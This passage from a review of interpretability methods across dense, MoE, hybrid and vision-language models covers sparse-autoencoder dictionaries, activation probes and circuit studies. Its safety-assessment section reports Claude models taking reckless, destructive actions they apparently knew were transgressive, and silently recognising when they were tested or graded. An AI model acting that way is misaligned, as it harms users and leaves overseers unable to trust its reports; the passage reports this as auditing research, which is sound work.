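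The paper reports that almost all of the dictionaries have very few "dead" features (features that are never active). It gives no reconstruction scores, so readers can't tell whether the dictionaries are as accurate for hybrids or MoE models as for dense transformers. A good test would run each model on the reconstructed activations and measure how much its predictions get worse. In an MoE model, even a small reconstruction error could change which experts the later layers select.

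The team tried the dictionaries in six applications:

| Application | Models named | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Steering replies | Qwen3 models | Suppressing a Chinese-language feature removed stray Chinese from an English reply |
| Finding redundant benchmarks | None | Feature-based ranking of 17 benchmarks correlated 0.85 with a ranking based on model scores |
| Detecting toxic text | Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B | F1 above 0.90 in English |
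| Writing safety-training data | Qwen3-8B | Safety accuracy of 77.75%, against 72.00% with untargeted synthetic data |
| Reducing language switches by fine-tuning | Qwen3, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models | More than half of the switches eliminated in most cases |
| Reducing endless repetition by reinforcement learning | Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-30B-A3B | Much less repetition than with ordinary training |

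None of these tests is reported to use a Qwen3.5 model, and only the last includes an MoE model. The evidence that the features are useful therefore comes almost entirely from dense transformers.

The toxicity detector is the simplest application. For each feature, the team compared how often it was active in toxic and in harmless texts, then kept up to ten with the largest differences. The detector calls a new text toxic if any of them is active anywhere in it. The baseline for its F1 score in English is 0.67, the score from calling every text toxic. Features chosen using English texts also worked well in Russian and French, but less well in Arabic, Chinese and Amharic. The paper does not compare the detector with an ordinary probe trained on the same activations, so it does not show whether the dictionary was needed.

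The repetition test is the only one that shows a feature affecting an MoE model's behavior. Models rarely repeat themselves endlessly during reinforcement learning, so they get few chances to learn to avoid it. The team therefore amplified repetition features while the model wrote one answer in each group, to supply a bad example. Repetition then fell much faster and further than with ordinary training in all three models, including Qwen3-30B-A3B.

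This suggests that SAE features can induce repetition in an MoE model, but not that they cause the repetition that occurs without intervention. Repetitive answers produced another way might have worked equally well as bad examples. In Qwen3-8B, the same features were also active when a user asked the model to repeat something, so they are not specific to unwanted repetition.

Researchers can examine some of the dictionaries without training anything. Neuronpedia has a browser for the features of Qwen3.5-27B, though visitors cannot yet run the model on new text there.

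### What the residual stream leaves out

A dictionary of the residual stream can be accurate without describing how an MoE layer produced its output. Suppose that on one prompt, two experts add 3 and 1 to the stream along a feature's direction, and on another prompt, a different expert alone adds 4. The total is the same, so the dictionary can show the same feature at the same strength in both cases, and the list of active features alone does not show which experts ran. An analyst can recover part of this information by combining the dictionary with the router's weights, as Lasy and colleagues did when they estimated which features raise an expert's score.

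The dictionary also misses information that a recurrent layer has stored but does not read out at the current token. This omission matters in practice. In Wang and Reid's tests, Mamba-2's state revealed unstated concepts better than its residual stream did.

Steering can still work in these models because the later layers read the residual stream. Adding a feature's direction to the stream changes the inputs to attention and the routers, and also changes what the recurrent layers store. Any of these changes may produce the intended change in output, and an analyst who looks only at the output cannot tell which one mattered.

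### Text features that respond to images

Dictionaries trained on text can also be tested on images. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three such dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

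The training data contained only text, but a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge was also active on pictures of the bridge. Three other features, for brain science, tourist attractions and transport infrastructure, were also active on relevant images. This is transfer from text to images within a single model.

The four features are not a representative sample, because Templeton and colleagues chose them for being easy to interpret. For text, they had another Claude model rate about 1,000 activations of each feature, and found that strong activations almost always fitted the feature's label. For images, they only showed examples. It is therefore unknown how many of the millions of features respond to matching images, or how often they respond to the wrong ones.

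*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a blog post, argues that most of the times the bridge feature is active, the input has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues also found that features are less specific when they activate weakly. The bridge feature, for example, responds weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. A strong response to a photograph is therefore much better evidence than a weak one.

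Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, tested the idea more systematically. They connected a CLIP image encoder to Gemma-2-2B with a linear projector and trained only the projector. Because this left the language model unchanged, its existing text dictionaries still fit it. If they described image positions badly, changes to the language model could not be the reason.

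They measured how accurately the dictionaries reconstructed the vectors at image positions and how many features were active there. They also asked GPT-4o whether any of the three most active features had a description that strongly matched something in the picture. All three measures settled at around layer 18 of 26. Before that, the dictionaries described the image positions poorly, so their labels in early layers could easily mislead an analyst.

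Claude's dictionaries came from the middle of the network. The equivalent in Gemma would be layer 13, well before the image positions aligned with text. The results are compatible, since four selected features can respond to images even if the dictionary describes most image positions badly. The alignment may also happen at a different depth in Claude.

Late alignment may not happen at all in some models. Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, repeated the experiment with three image encoders. They again found late alignment in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, but not in Llama-3.1-8B, where image positions stayed hard to reconstruct and activated many features in every layer. Gemma and Llama are both dense transformers, so experts and recurrence don't explain the failure. Either the models or the dictionaries could be the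 cause, because different groups made the dictionaries for the two families.

Other work on open models provides weaker evidence about text-trained dictionaries. *Line of Sight* (2025) set out to extend Anthropic's finding to open models, but trained its SAEs on images and text together. These SAEs can learn image features directly, so they don't test whether text features carry over to images. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) found that, for most of the object classes it examined in LLaVA 1.5, pictures and text about the same class shared some of their most active features. The paper calls this result preliminary and qualitative.

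### Making image vectors fit a text dictionary

Kravets and colleagues then tried to produce the missing alignment. Their method, VISTA, also trains only the projector, but adds a second term to the usual training loss:

total loss = error in predicting the text + error of the text dictionaries at image positions

The second term is the squared difference between each image vector and its reconstruction, averaged over the image positions and the chosen layers. In most experiments, the chosen layers were the language model's first five. The projector so learns to produce vectors that help the model answer and that can be reconstructed from the existing text features.

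With DINOv2 as the image encoder and Gemma-2-2B as the language model, VISTA roughly tripled how often one of the three most active features matched the picture. In Llama, it raised the match rate to about the level in Gemma. The gains also held for drawings, paintings and other images unlike the photographs used in training.

Kravets and colleagues tested whether the model uses these features by trying to change its image descriptions. In each of 100 photographs, they selected the image positions covering one object and subtracted that object's text feature or added the feature for a different object. A successful edit scored 2 if the rest of the description stayed accurate and 1 if it gained invented details, while a failed edit scored 0. The table compares the average scores for projectors trained with and without the dictionary term, all with Gemma-2-2B.

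| Image encoder | Removal, ordinary | Removal, VISTA | Replacement, ordinary | Replacement, VISTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.22 | 1.43 | 0.06 | 1.46 |
| I-JEPA | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| CLIP | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.18 |

VISTA improved editing substantially with DINOv2 but made it slightly worse with CLIP, the encoder that Venhoff and colleagues had used. This is probably because CLIP doesn't keep information about an object at the object's position. When a feature matched an object in the picture, the position where it was most active lay within that object 93% of the time with DINOv2 but only 20% with CLIP. With CLIP, editing only the positions that cover a cat may therefore miss most of the information the model has received about the cat.

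Even successful removals could have odd results. After Kravets and colleagues subtracted a feature to remove a cat from a picture of a couch, the model described a person sitting there in a white shirt and red scarf. Subtraction alters the vectors but leaves them in place, and the language model still processes them.

VISTA changes the model it is meant to explain. With VISTA, Llama with DINOv2 improved from 41.0% to 51.6% on GQA, a visual question-answering test, while Gemma-2-9B with CLIP fell from 49.6% to 44.2%. The language model's weights are the same in each comparison, but the vectors it receives differ enough to change many answers. The features found after VISTA training therefore describe the retrained system, and the original may have represented the same picture differently.

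The method still shows that the language model can use image vectors written in the format of its text features, and that Llama often benefits from them. If a developer trained a model this way from the start, the labels would apply to the model that people use. An auditor who retrained the projector of a released model would be studying a modified copy, which might correctly read an image that the released model misreads.

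### Fitting the dictionary to the model

The alternative is to retrain the dictionary and leave the vision-language model unchanged. Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) did this for three models in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, starting each time from a dictionary made for the underlying text model. For InternVL3.5-2B, which is built on Qwen3-1.7B, the starting dictionary came from Qwen-Scope.

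Batra and colleagues retrained each dictionary on activations from 50,000 pairs of images and questions, using the image positions, the text positions or both. Dictionaries retrained on text positions had the lowest reconstruction error and stayed closest to the originals. Those retrained on data that included image positions changed more, especially in early layers, where Venhoff and colleagues also found the poorest fit. They therefore used the text positions for the rest of their study, reasoning that these can attend to the image and so still reflect its content.

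To find the features that multimodal training had changed, the study measured the cosine similarity between each feature's directions before and after the dictionary was retrained. It kept features that were in the lowest quarter for similarity and active when the model received images. These made up about 5% of features in the Llama-based model, 20% in the Gemma-based one and 13% in InternVL. The percentages don't measure how much multimodal training changed each model, because there is a lowest quarter however small the changes are. Retraining a dictionary on a narrow set of questions could also rotate some directions by itself.

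Interventions give better evidence that the selected features matter. Batra and colleagues removed one feature's direction at a time from the text positions in every layer. For the features with the largest effects, this lowered accuracy on questions about spatial relations by 10 to 15 points on average, depending on the model, while accuracy on general questions about images changed by at most 1.5 points. These averages are probably higher than the typical effect, because they tested each feature on the examples that activated it most and then reported the most damaging features. But the small effect on general questions suggests that removing the features did not simply break the models.

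### Probes in deployed models

A probe needs only labelled examples of what it should detect, not a dictionary, which makes it attractive for monitoring a model in use. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes such a monitor, built at the AI company Reflection AI for its model Beam-501B-A23B. By the usual naming convention, this is an MoE model with 501 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active per token.

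The monitor reads the residual stream at selected layers after every token. It compresses each layer's vector into a smaller set of numbers and passes them to a small recurrent network, which keeps track of the conversation so far. It then outputs a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the current text is to be harmful. The whole monitor has about 350,000 parameters, a tiny fraction of Beam's.

Alfano and colleagues trained the probe on more than a million labelled pieces of conversations in which an AI agent carries out computing tasks. They set its threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of the harmless conversations in a validation set. It then caught 93.1% of harmful pieces in new conversations, compared with 72.7% for a monitor that read the text with the language model Kimi K3. When Beam served 64 users at once, running the probe on an extra processor slowed its output by 0.6%.

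Part of the probe's lead may come from training on the same kind of labels it was tested on, which a language model produced by working through a fixed set of questions about the company's policy. In a replay of earlier attacks on Beam, the probe would have cut the attack success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%, but attackers in a replay can't adapt to the probe. Alfano and colleagues note that probes used alone are usually less accurate than classifiers based on a language model, so developers often combine the two.

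The result shows that a probe can work well at very large scale in a model that is almost certainly an MoE. Beam's residual stream evidently contains information that separates harmful from harmless requests, but the result doesn't show which experts supply that information or whether Beam uses it.

Google has also added probes to production versions of Gemini, according to the acknowledgements in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026).

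### Dictionaries in safety assessments

Anthropic uses dictionaries for a different purpose, to look for signs of misbehaviour that a model's output does not reveal. Its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on such "white-box" methods. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on the card, the company trained an SAE at about two-thirds of the depth of a version of the model saved during post-training. The SAE's features included "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Anthropic then used gradients to estimate which features had influenced the model's behaviour.

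When assessing a later model, Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic found that it sometimes took reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goals. The company concluded from its interpretability analyses that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. It also found that the model often recognised when it was being tested or graded, and did not always mention this in its written reasoning.

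According to Digital Applied's (2026) summary of the system card for the related Claude Fable 5, in about 24% of training episodes on coding tasks where the model had a high risk of exploiting the grader, interpretability tools found signs that it recognised it was being graded. The model almost never mentioned this in its text in those episodes. The recognition reportedly affected how the model presented its work, for example by making it hedge more, but did not change the code itself.

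These findings are useful to an auditor because someone reading only the model's output would have missed them. They are also hard to check, because the output contains no statement to compare them with. The label "guilt and shame" on a feature describes the examples that activate it, which could include any text about wrongdoing. Interventions can show whether the feature also affects what the model does.

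Outsiders can infer little from such results about transfer between architectures. Anthropic withheld the size of Claude 3 Sonnet for safety and competitive reasons. Readers would also need to know whether a closed model contains experts or recurrent layers to count a success as evidence about those designs. The architecture also affects how far to trust the methods. Xu, Zhang and colleagues found that gradient estimates can be badly wrong in an MoE model when an intervention changes the route, and the Mythos Preview assessment used estimates of this kind. Anyone can record the router's choices and repeat the intervention in an open model such as Qwen3.5, but only the company and those it gives access can run such checks on Claude or Gemini.

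## Which models and tasks the published results cover

Most published evidence about mechanisms comes from open models, because outsiders can rarely inspect closed ones. Much of it comes from small dense transformers solving short artificial tasks. Anyone who generalises from these results to other models assumes that the models and tasks studied are typical.

Nobody appears to have published a systematic count of the models and tasks in interpretability papers. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, recorded the architecture and size of the models in each paper they reviewed, which would allow such a count. But they gave priority to papers on transformers, so the count would exaggerate how dominant transformers are. Another survey, *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), classifies papers by the component they study and the methods they use, but not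 by model.

Other reviews give only general judgements. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), the vast majority of research had focused on convolutional image models, text models based on BERT (an early transformer that reads a whole passage at once) and text models based on GPT. Almost two years later, Barez and colleagues described six research programmes whose aims mostly don't depend on the architecture, but whose typical methods and best-known studies focus almost entirely on transformers. They say researchers have adapted some methods to state-space and vision-language models "with varying success".

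It is also unclear what a better sample would include. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) points out that a model's mechanisms can depend on its architecture, starting weights and training data. A researcher who finds a circuit in GPT-2 has no agreed way to predict which other models should contain it. Trott notes a similar problem in cognitive science, which has long over-represented English speakers from Western, industrialised countries.

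### A benchmark of dense models

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods on fixed models and tasks. Its four models differ in size, family and ability, but all are dense transformers. The tasks are IOI, arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and ARC, a set of school science questions. The benchmark includes IOI and arithmetic because researchers had already studied them extensively, and the other two because researchers had not.

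The table shows each model's accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Parameters | IOI | Colour questions | Addition | Subtraction | ARC, easy | ARC, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.1B | 92 | 6 | 0 | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B | 99 | 100 | 37 | 29 | 73 | 58 |
| Gemma 2 | 2B | 83 | 100 | 65 | 43 | 79 | 59 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B | 71 | 92 | 96 | 88 | 93 | 79 |

GPT-2 small can do only one of the four tasks. Circuit analysis makes sense only if a model can generally do the task, so researchers who use GPT-2 small have few tasks to study. Mueller and colleagues add that GPT-2 small may use qualitatively different mechanisms from larger models trained on more data.

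In the benchmark, attribution patching and methods that learn which components to keep were best at finding circuits. This ranking may not hold for other architectures. In MoE models, for example, attribution patching can make large errors when the model switches experts in later layers.

Researchers still use GPT-2 small. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (November 2026) tested IOI on OpenAI's version and on five copies that other researchers had trained from different random seeds. At one threshold, a circuit needed two or three heads in the copies and four in OpenAI's version. Retraining helps separate the effects of chance from the effects of design, and it takes much less compute with a small model.

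### Why researchers choose small models and short tasks

Small models take little compute to run. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* ran 300 IOI prompts through GPT-2 small and recorded the activations in about ten minutes on a laptop. It could also use an existing SAE and compare its results with earlier work on the same task. Each study of GPT-2 small makes the model more convenient for later studies by adding to the tools and results they can use.

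IOI is also easy to score because the answer is a single token, and researchers can change the names or the place while keeping the rest of the sentence fixed. These advantages can bias the results.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* notes that most current research studies single-token answers, which show how a model makes one prediction but not how it plans or carries out a longer task. These methods also fit some architectures poorly. Barez and colleagues point out that diffusion language models fill in tokens at several positions at once, so they have no single next token to explain.

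Short prompts may also make architectures look more alike than they are. The IOI prompts in the laptop study were about 15 to 25 tokens long, and their two or three names hardly test the capacity of Mamba's fixed-size state. A fixed sentence template may have a similar effect in MoE models by sending most prompts through similar experts. A circuit could then seem stable but fail on more varied text.

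What an experiment measures depends partly on the contrast between its two prompts. Mueller and colleagues point out that if the corrupted prompt in an indirect object identification (IOI) experiment replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random name. An experiment that swaps the two names in the prompt measures something else, though researchers may call both IOI.

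### What happens when the prompt changes

Accuracy on IOI can depend heavily on details that seem irrelevant, such as the object named in the prompt. In the laptop study, GPT-2 small failed on 93.3% of the prompts in which one person gives another "the keys", but on only 7.5% of the prompts with the other seven objects. Without the 45 prompts about keys, its accuracy would have been 92.5%, close to its score on MIB, instead of 79.7%. A comparison of IOI accuracy in two architectures could therefore depend on which objects the researchers put in the template.

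The study also shows that a narrow set of prompts can suggest a false mechanism. The SAE feature most strongly associated with failure had the label "cryptographic keys", which suggested that the model was confusing two meanings of "key". But removing the feature did not improve accuracy on those prompts, which went from 6.7% to 4.4%. When the researchers generated new prompts with five random seeds, the high failure rate for keys persisted, but this feature had the strongest association with failure for only one seed.

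Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit on new prompts. Researchers usually describe the circuit as finding the names, ruling out the repeated one and returning the other. To break this procedure, Nainani and colleagues repeated the correct name too, for example by inserting "Mary was happy" before John gives away the drink. In another version, Mary's name appears three times.

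The table shows the logit difference in the full model and in the circuit alone. Faithfulness here is the circuit's logit difference divided by the full model's, so the ideal value is 1.

| Mentions of the correct name | Full model | Circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One (original prompt) | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The circuit did better than the full model because the test procedure ablates every path outside the circuit. After this ablation, the second "John" is the only word whose information still reaches the duplicate-token heads, so the circuit always rules out "John". In the full model, the repeated "Mary" also reaches these heads, and one of the S-inhibition heads divides its attention between the two names. The original prompts could not reveal this problem because they repeat only one name.

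When Nainani and colleagues searched for circuits on the new prompts, they found all of the original heads again, and 92% and 85% of the connections overlapped. GPT-2 small therefore seems to reuse the same components, but the three-step description of what they do is incomplete. Researchers looking for the IOI circuit in Mamba could make the same mistake if they test a description only on the prompts they used to develop it.

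*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) found more variation by tracing a separate circuit for each prompt. The method looks for the signals that cause an attention head to attend to a particular token. In GPT-2 small, the circuit depended strongly on the order of the names. In Pythia-160M, it depended more on small changes in wording. Across translations of the task, the models reused many of the same components, but the signals between them often differed.

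A language model also wrote a description of each signal. By a statistical test, the descriptions fitted the signals' strongest examples better than random text for 63% of signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma 2 2B. This could mean that signals are harder to describe in larger models, but the three models also come from different families. The circuits were similar in size, averaging 85 nodes in GPT-2 small and 87 in Gemma.

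However, different circuits can implement the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested five Pythia models on copying a token from an earlier sequence, using words that ranged from common to rare. An automated search found 75 circuits, and those for rare words were larger and contained different connections. Yet circuits found with one group of words also worked on the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most groups shared achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

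Repeated searches found different circuits even when they used equally common words. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the search picks one of many equivalent circuits. Researchers should therefore repeat the search within each model before interpreting a difference between a dense model and an MoE model. They should also test only the connections the search selected, because keeping every outgoing connection of the selected components, as most studies do, raised apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points.

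### What happens in larger models

Wang, Variengien and colleagues thought their work on GPT-2 small could be extended to larger models and more complex tasks. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) tested the extension to larger models on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, more than 500 times as many as GPT-2 small. The task was to give the letter of the correct answer to a multiple-choice question. Activation patching and two other standard methods worked without major changes and identified a small set of important heads and feed-forward layers.

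The explanation of those heads was less successful. They seemed to represent an answer's position in the list, such as "second item", which is enough when the options are labelled A to D. When the researchers randomised the labels, position explained only part of the heads' behaviour. The methods therefore transferred to a much larger dense model, but the explanation held only partly when the task changed slightly.

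There is also evidence that findings recur across model sizes within one family. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, Tigges and colleagues (2024) found consistent IOI circuits in Pythia models of different sizes. Trott adds that Tigges and colleagues followed several circuits through training and found that they developed similarly at each size.

Trott ran a related test with nine random seeds for each of four Pythia models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Heads that attend to the previous token emerged at around 1,000 training steps in all of them, though somewhat earlier in the larger models. The heads' location varied more than their timing, especially between model sizes. These results are good evidence that a common attention pattern develops reliably in one model family, but weaker evidence about what the heads do. Trott measured only where the heads attend, and Xu found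 that attention patterns can be a poor guide to which heads matter.

*Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compared three types of circuit in six models and found that the type of attention predicted a circuit's shape better than the number of parameters did. Where groups of heads share keys and values, circuits were concentrated in one or two heads, and ablating those heads had a clear effect. Circuits were more spread out in models where every head has its own keys and values.

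*Convergence Without Understanding* found almost the opposite, since its single-head interventions worked much less often in models with shared keys and values. The two papers may have measured different things, but the conflict shows that six models are too few to settle the question. Newer models also often share keys and values, so the effect of attention type is hard to separate from the effect of differences in training.

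Researchers have found the state-capitals circuit in models from more than one developer. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model first retrieves Texas and then Austin. Anthropic's researchers found this in closed models, and others found it in Llama 3.1 8B. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) then automated the analysis, using software to group neurons with similar roles and a language model to describe each group.

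In Llama 3.1 8B, ablating a group for capital cities changed the top answer from "Austin" to "Texas" with 93.4% probability, as expected if the model had completed the first step but not the second. Arora, Wu and colleagues repeated the analysis on Qwen3 32B and found a cleaner circuit, with one broad group for capitals and others for particular states. Ablating the broad group reduced the probability of "Austin" from nearly 100% to 1%, but the most likely output was then a formatting mark, and "Texas" was not among the top five. The circuit seems similar, but the test separates the two steps less clearly than it did in Llama. Both models are dense, so the comparison does not test the effect of experts or recurrence.

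Published examples may also be unusually clear. Mazur and colleagues, for example, chose theirs from about 150 attribution graphs. To estimate how often a method works on a new architecture, researchers would need to choose prompts before seeing the graphs and report all results.

### Assumptions that papers leave unstated

A result is also harder to transfer if the original paper leaves its assumptions unstated. *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) audits ten well-known interpretability papers for the assumptions behind their causal claims. Activation patching, for example, assumes that the patch does not activate a previously idle parallel circuit. Backup heads can violate this assumption in GPT-2, as can a switch of experts in an MoE model.

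None of the ten papers had a section on such assumptions. Six discussed them partially and four did not state them. Half supported a causal claim with a measure such as faithfulness without explaining why a high score would identify the cause. Only two clearly separated these questions, and both were written mainly to criticise existing methods.

Lin and Liu selected the papers by hand, and a single person coded them, so the numbers don't measure how common the problem is. In a follow-up, two people coded 30 papers from their titles, abstracts and publication details. They also found no sections dedicated to assumptions, but a paper can discuss its assumptions in detail even if the abstract doesn't mention them. The coders agreed only 57% of the time on how well a paper disclosed its assumptions. The audit shows that several influential papers leave important assumptions unstated, which makes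 it harder to know what to check before using their methods on another architecture.

### Studies of transfer have similar limits

Studies of other architectures often reuse tasks from research on dense transformers. The table lists the main studies that looked for mechanisms or tested them by intervention. For MoE models, it gives total parameters, with active parameters in brackets.

| Study | Type of model | Parameters | Main tasks |
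|---|---|---|---|
| Arora, Rathi and colleagues | State-space and other designs | Small, trained from scratch | Look up one of 32 pairs |
| Wang, Ge and colleagues (circuit) | State-space | 130M | Continue a repeated random sequence |
| Ensign and Garriga-Alonso | State-space | 370M | IOI with three names |
| *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* | State-space | 2.8B | Complete a fact |
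| Jiang and Zhang | State-space | 130M to 2.8B | Predict text after a boundary; retrieve an item |
| Paulo and colleagues | State-space and other recurrent | 2.8B and 7B | Answer two-choice questions |
| Bick and colleagues (hybrid) | Hybrid | 7B | Choose the letter of an answer |
| *Who Asks, Who Answers* | Hybrid, one with experts | 0.8B to 35B | Look up one of eight entries |
| Xu | MoE | 7B (1B) | IOI and three other short completions |
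| Lu and colleagues | MoE | 30B (3B) and 47B (13B) | Complete a fact |
| Xu, Zhang and colleagues | MoE | 26B (4B) and 35B (3B) | Answer multiple-choice exam questions |
| Nikankin and colleagues | Vision-language | 7B to 12B | Count objects, do arithmetic and three other short tasks |
| Salazar and colleagues | Vision-language | 4B | Name or locate an object |
| *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* | Vision-language | 4B | Answer short questions about a picture |

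The largest model in the table is Mixtral, with 47 billion parameters. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B has more than eight times as many, and Kimi K3 has about 60 times as many. Researchers have trained probes on models larger than Mixtral and measured their activations, but these studies did not trace circuits.

Nearly all the tasks have an answer of one word, number or letter, and none requires a model to use tools or work through a long assignment. Xu, Zhang and colleagues used exam questions, which are harder than the other tasks, but their interventions changed only the last token of the question. A mechanism that develops over hundreds of generated tokens would not appear in any of these experiments.

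Few studies examine models that differ from the dense text transformer in more than one way. All the vision-language models in the table are dense, so none of the studies tests how a model with both experts and recurrent layers, such as Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, processes images.

Familiar tasks are also useful for studying new architectures. Researchers could compare name-mover heads in Pythia and OLMoE only because both models can do IOI, and simple recall tasks showed that Mamba can retrieve a value within one layer. If every study of a new architecture used a new task, a different circuit could be due to either the task or the architecture. A sensible design would keep one familiar task for comparison and add a longer or more varied one to test what is new in the architecture, such as Mamba's limited memory or an MoE model's router.

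### Whether to study other architectures now

Some researchers want the field to study a wider range of models soon. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that future frontier models may use different architectures and will probably be multimodal, so researchers may need methods that work on all of them. It also argues that researchers who study only transformers cannot tell which findings are specific to transformers.

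Others think researchers should first show that the methods are useful on at least one kind of model. If circuit analysis cannot yet solve a practical problem in a dense text model, they see little reason to expect that switching to image or recurrent models will help. They accept some work on other architectures as a reasonable way to spread the risk, but don't consider it urgent.

Some evidence supports their view. On MIB, SAE features were no better than ordinary neurons for locating the variables a model uses. In the laptop study, the 100 best SAE features predicted failures about as well as the raw activations. Barez and colleagues also say that the link between mechanistic understanding and safer systems remains largely untested. They recommend estimating how much a large investment in interpretability would improve safety, compared with other uses of the money, before making it.

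Supporters of studying other kinds of model reply that some might be easier to understand than language models. An image generator can be much smaller than a language model with comparably impressive abilities. For some image models, researchers know exactly what the correct output should be, which they rarely do for text. Researchers working with images may also have to recognise features that have no ready-made name, whereas those studying language tend to look for concepts people already use.

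The disagreement matters more for circuit analysis than for methods that use only the residual stream. Reflection AI's misuse probe was useful in a very large model that almost certainly has experts, without anyone first tracing a circuit there. Expert switches and recurrent states can make circuit analysis methods that work on dense models give wrong answers. Many current models are MoE models or hybrids, so testing circuit analysis on these architectures is part of showing that it is useful for auditing current models.

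Adding an MoE model and a hybrid model to MIB would be a modest first step. It would show whether the methods that perform best on dense transformers also perform best on these architectures.
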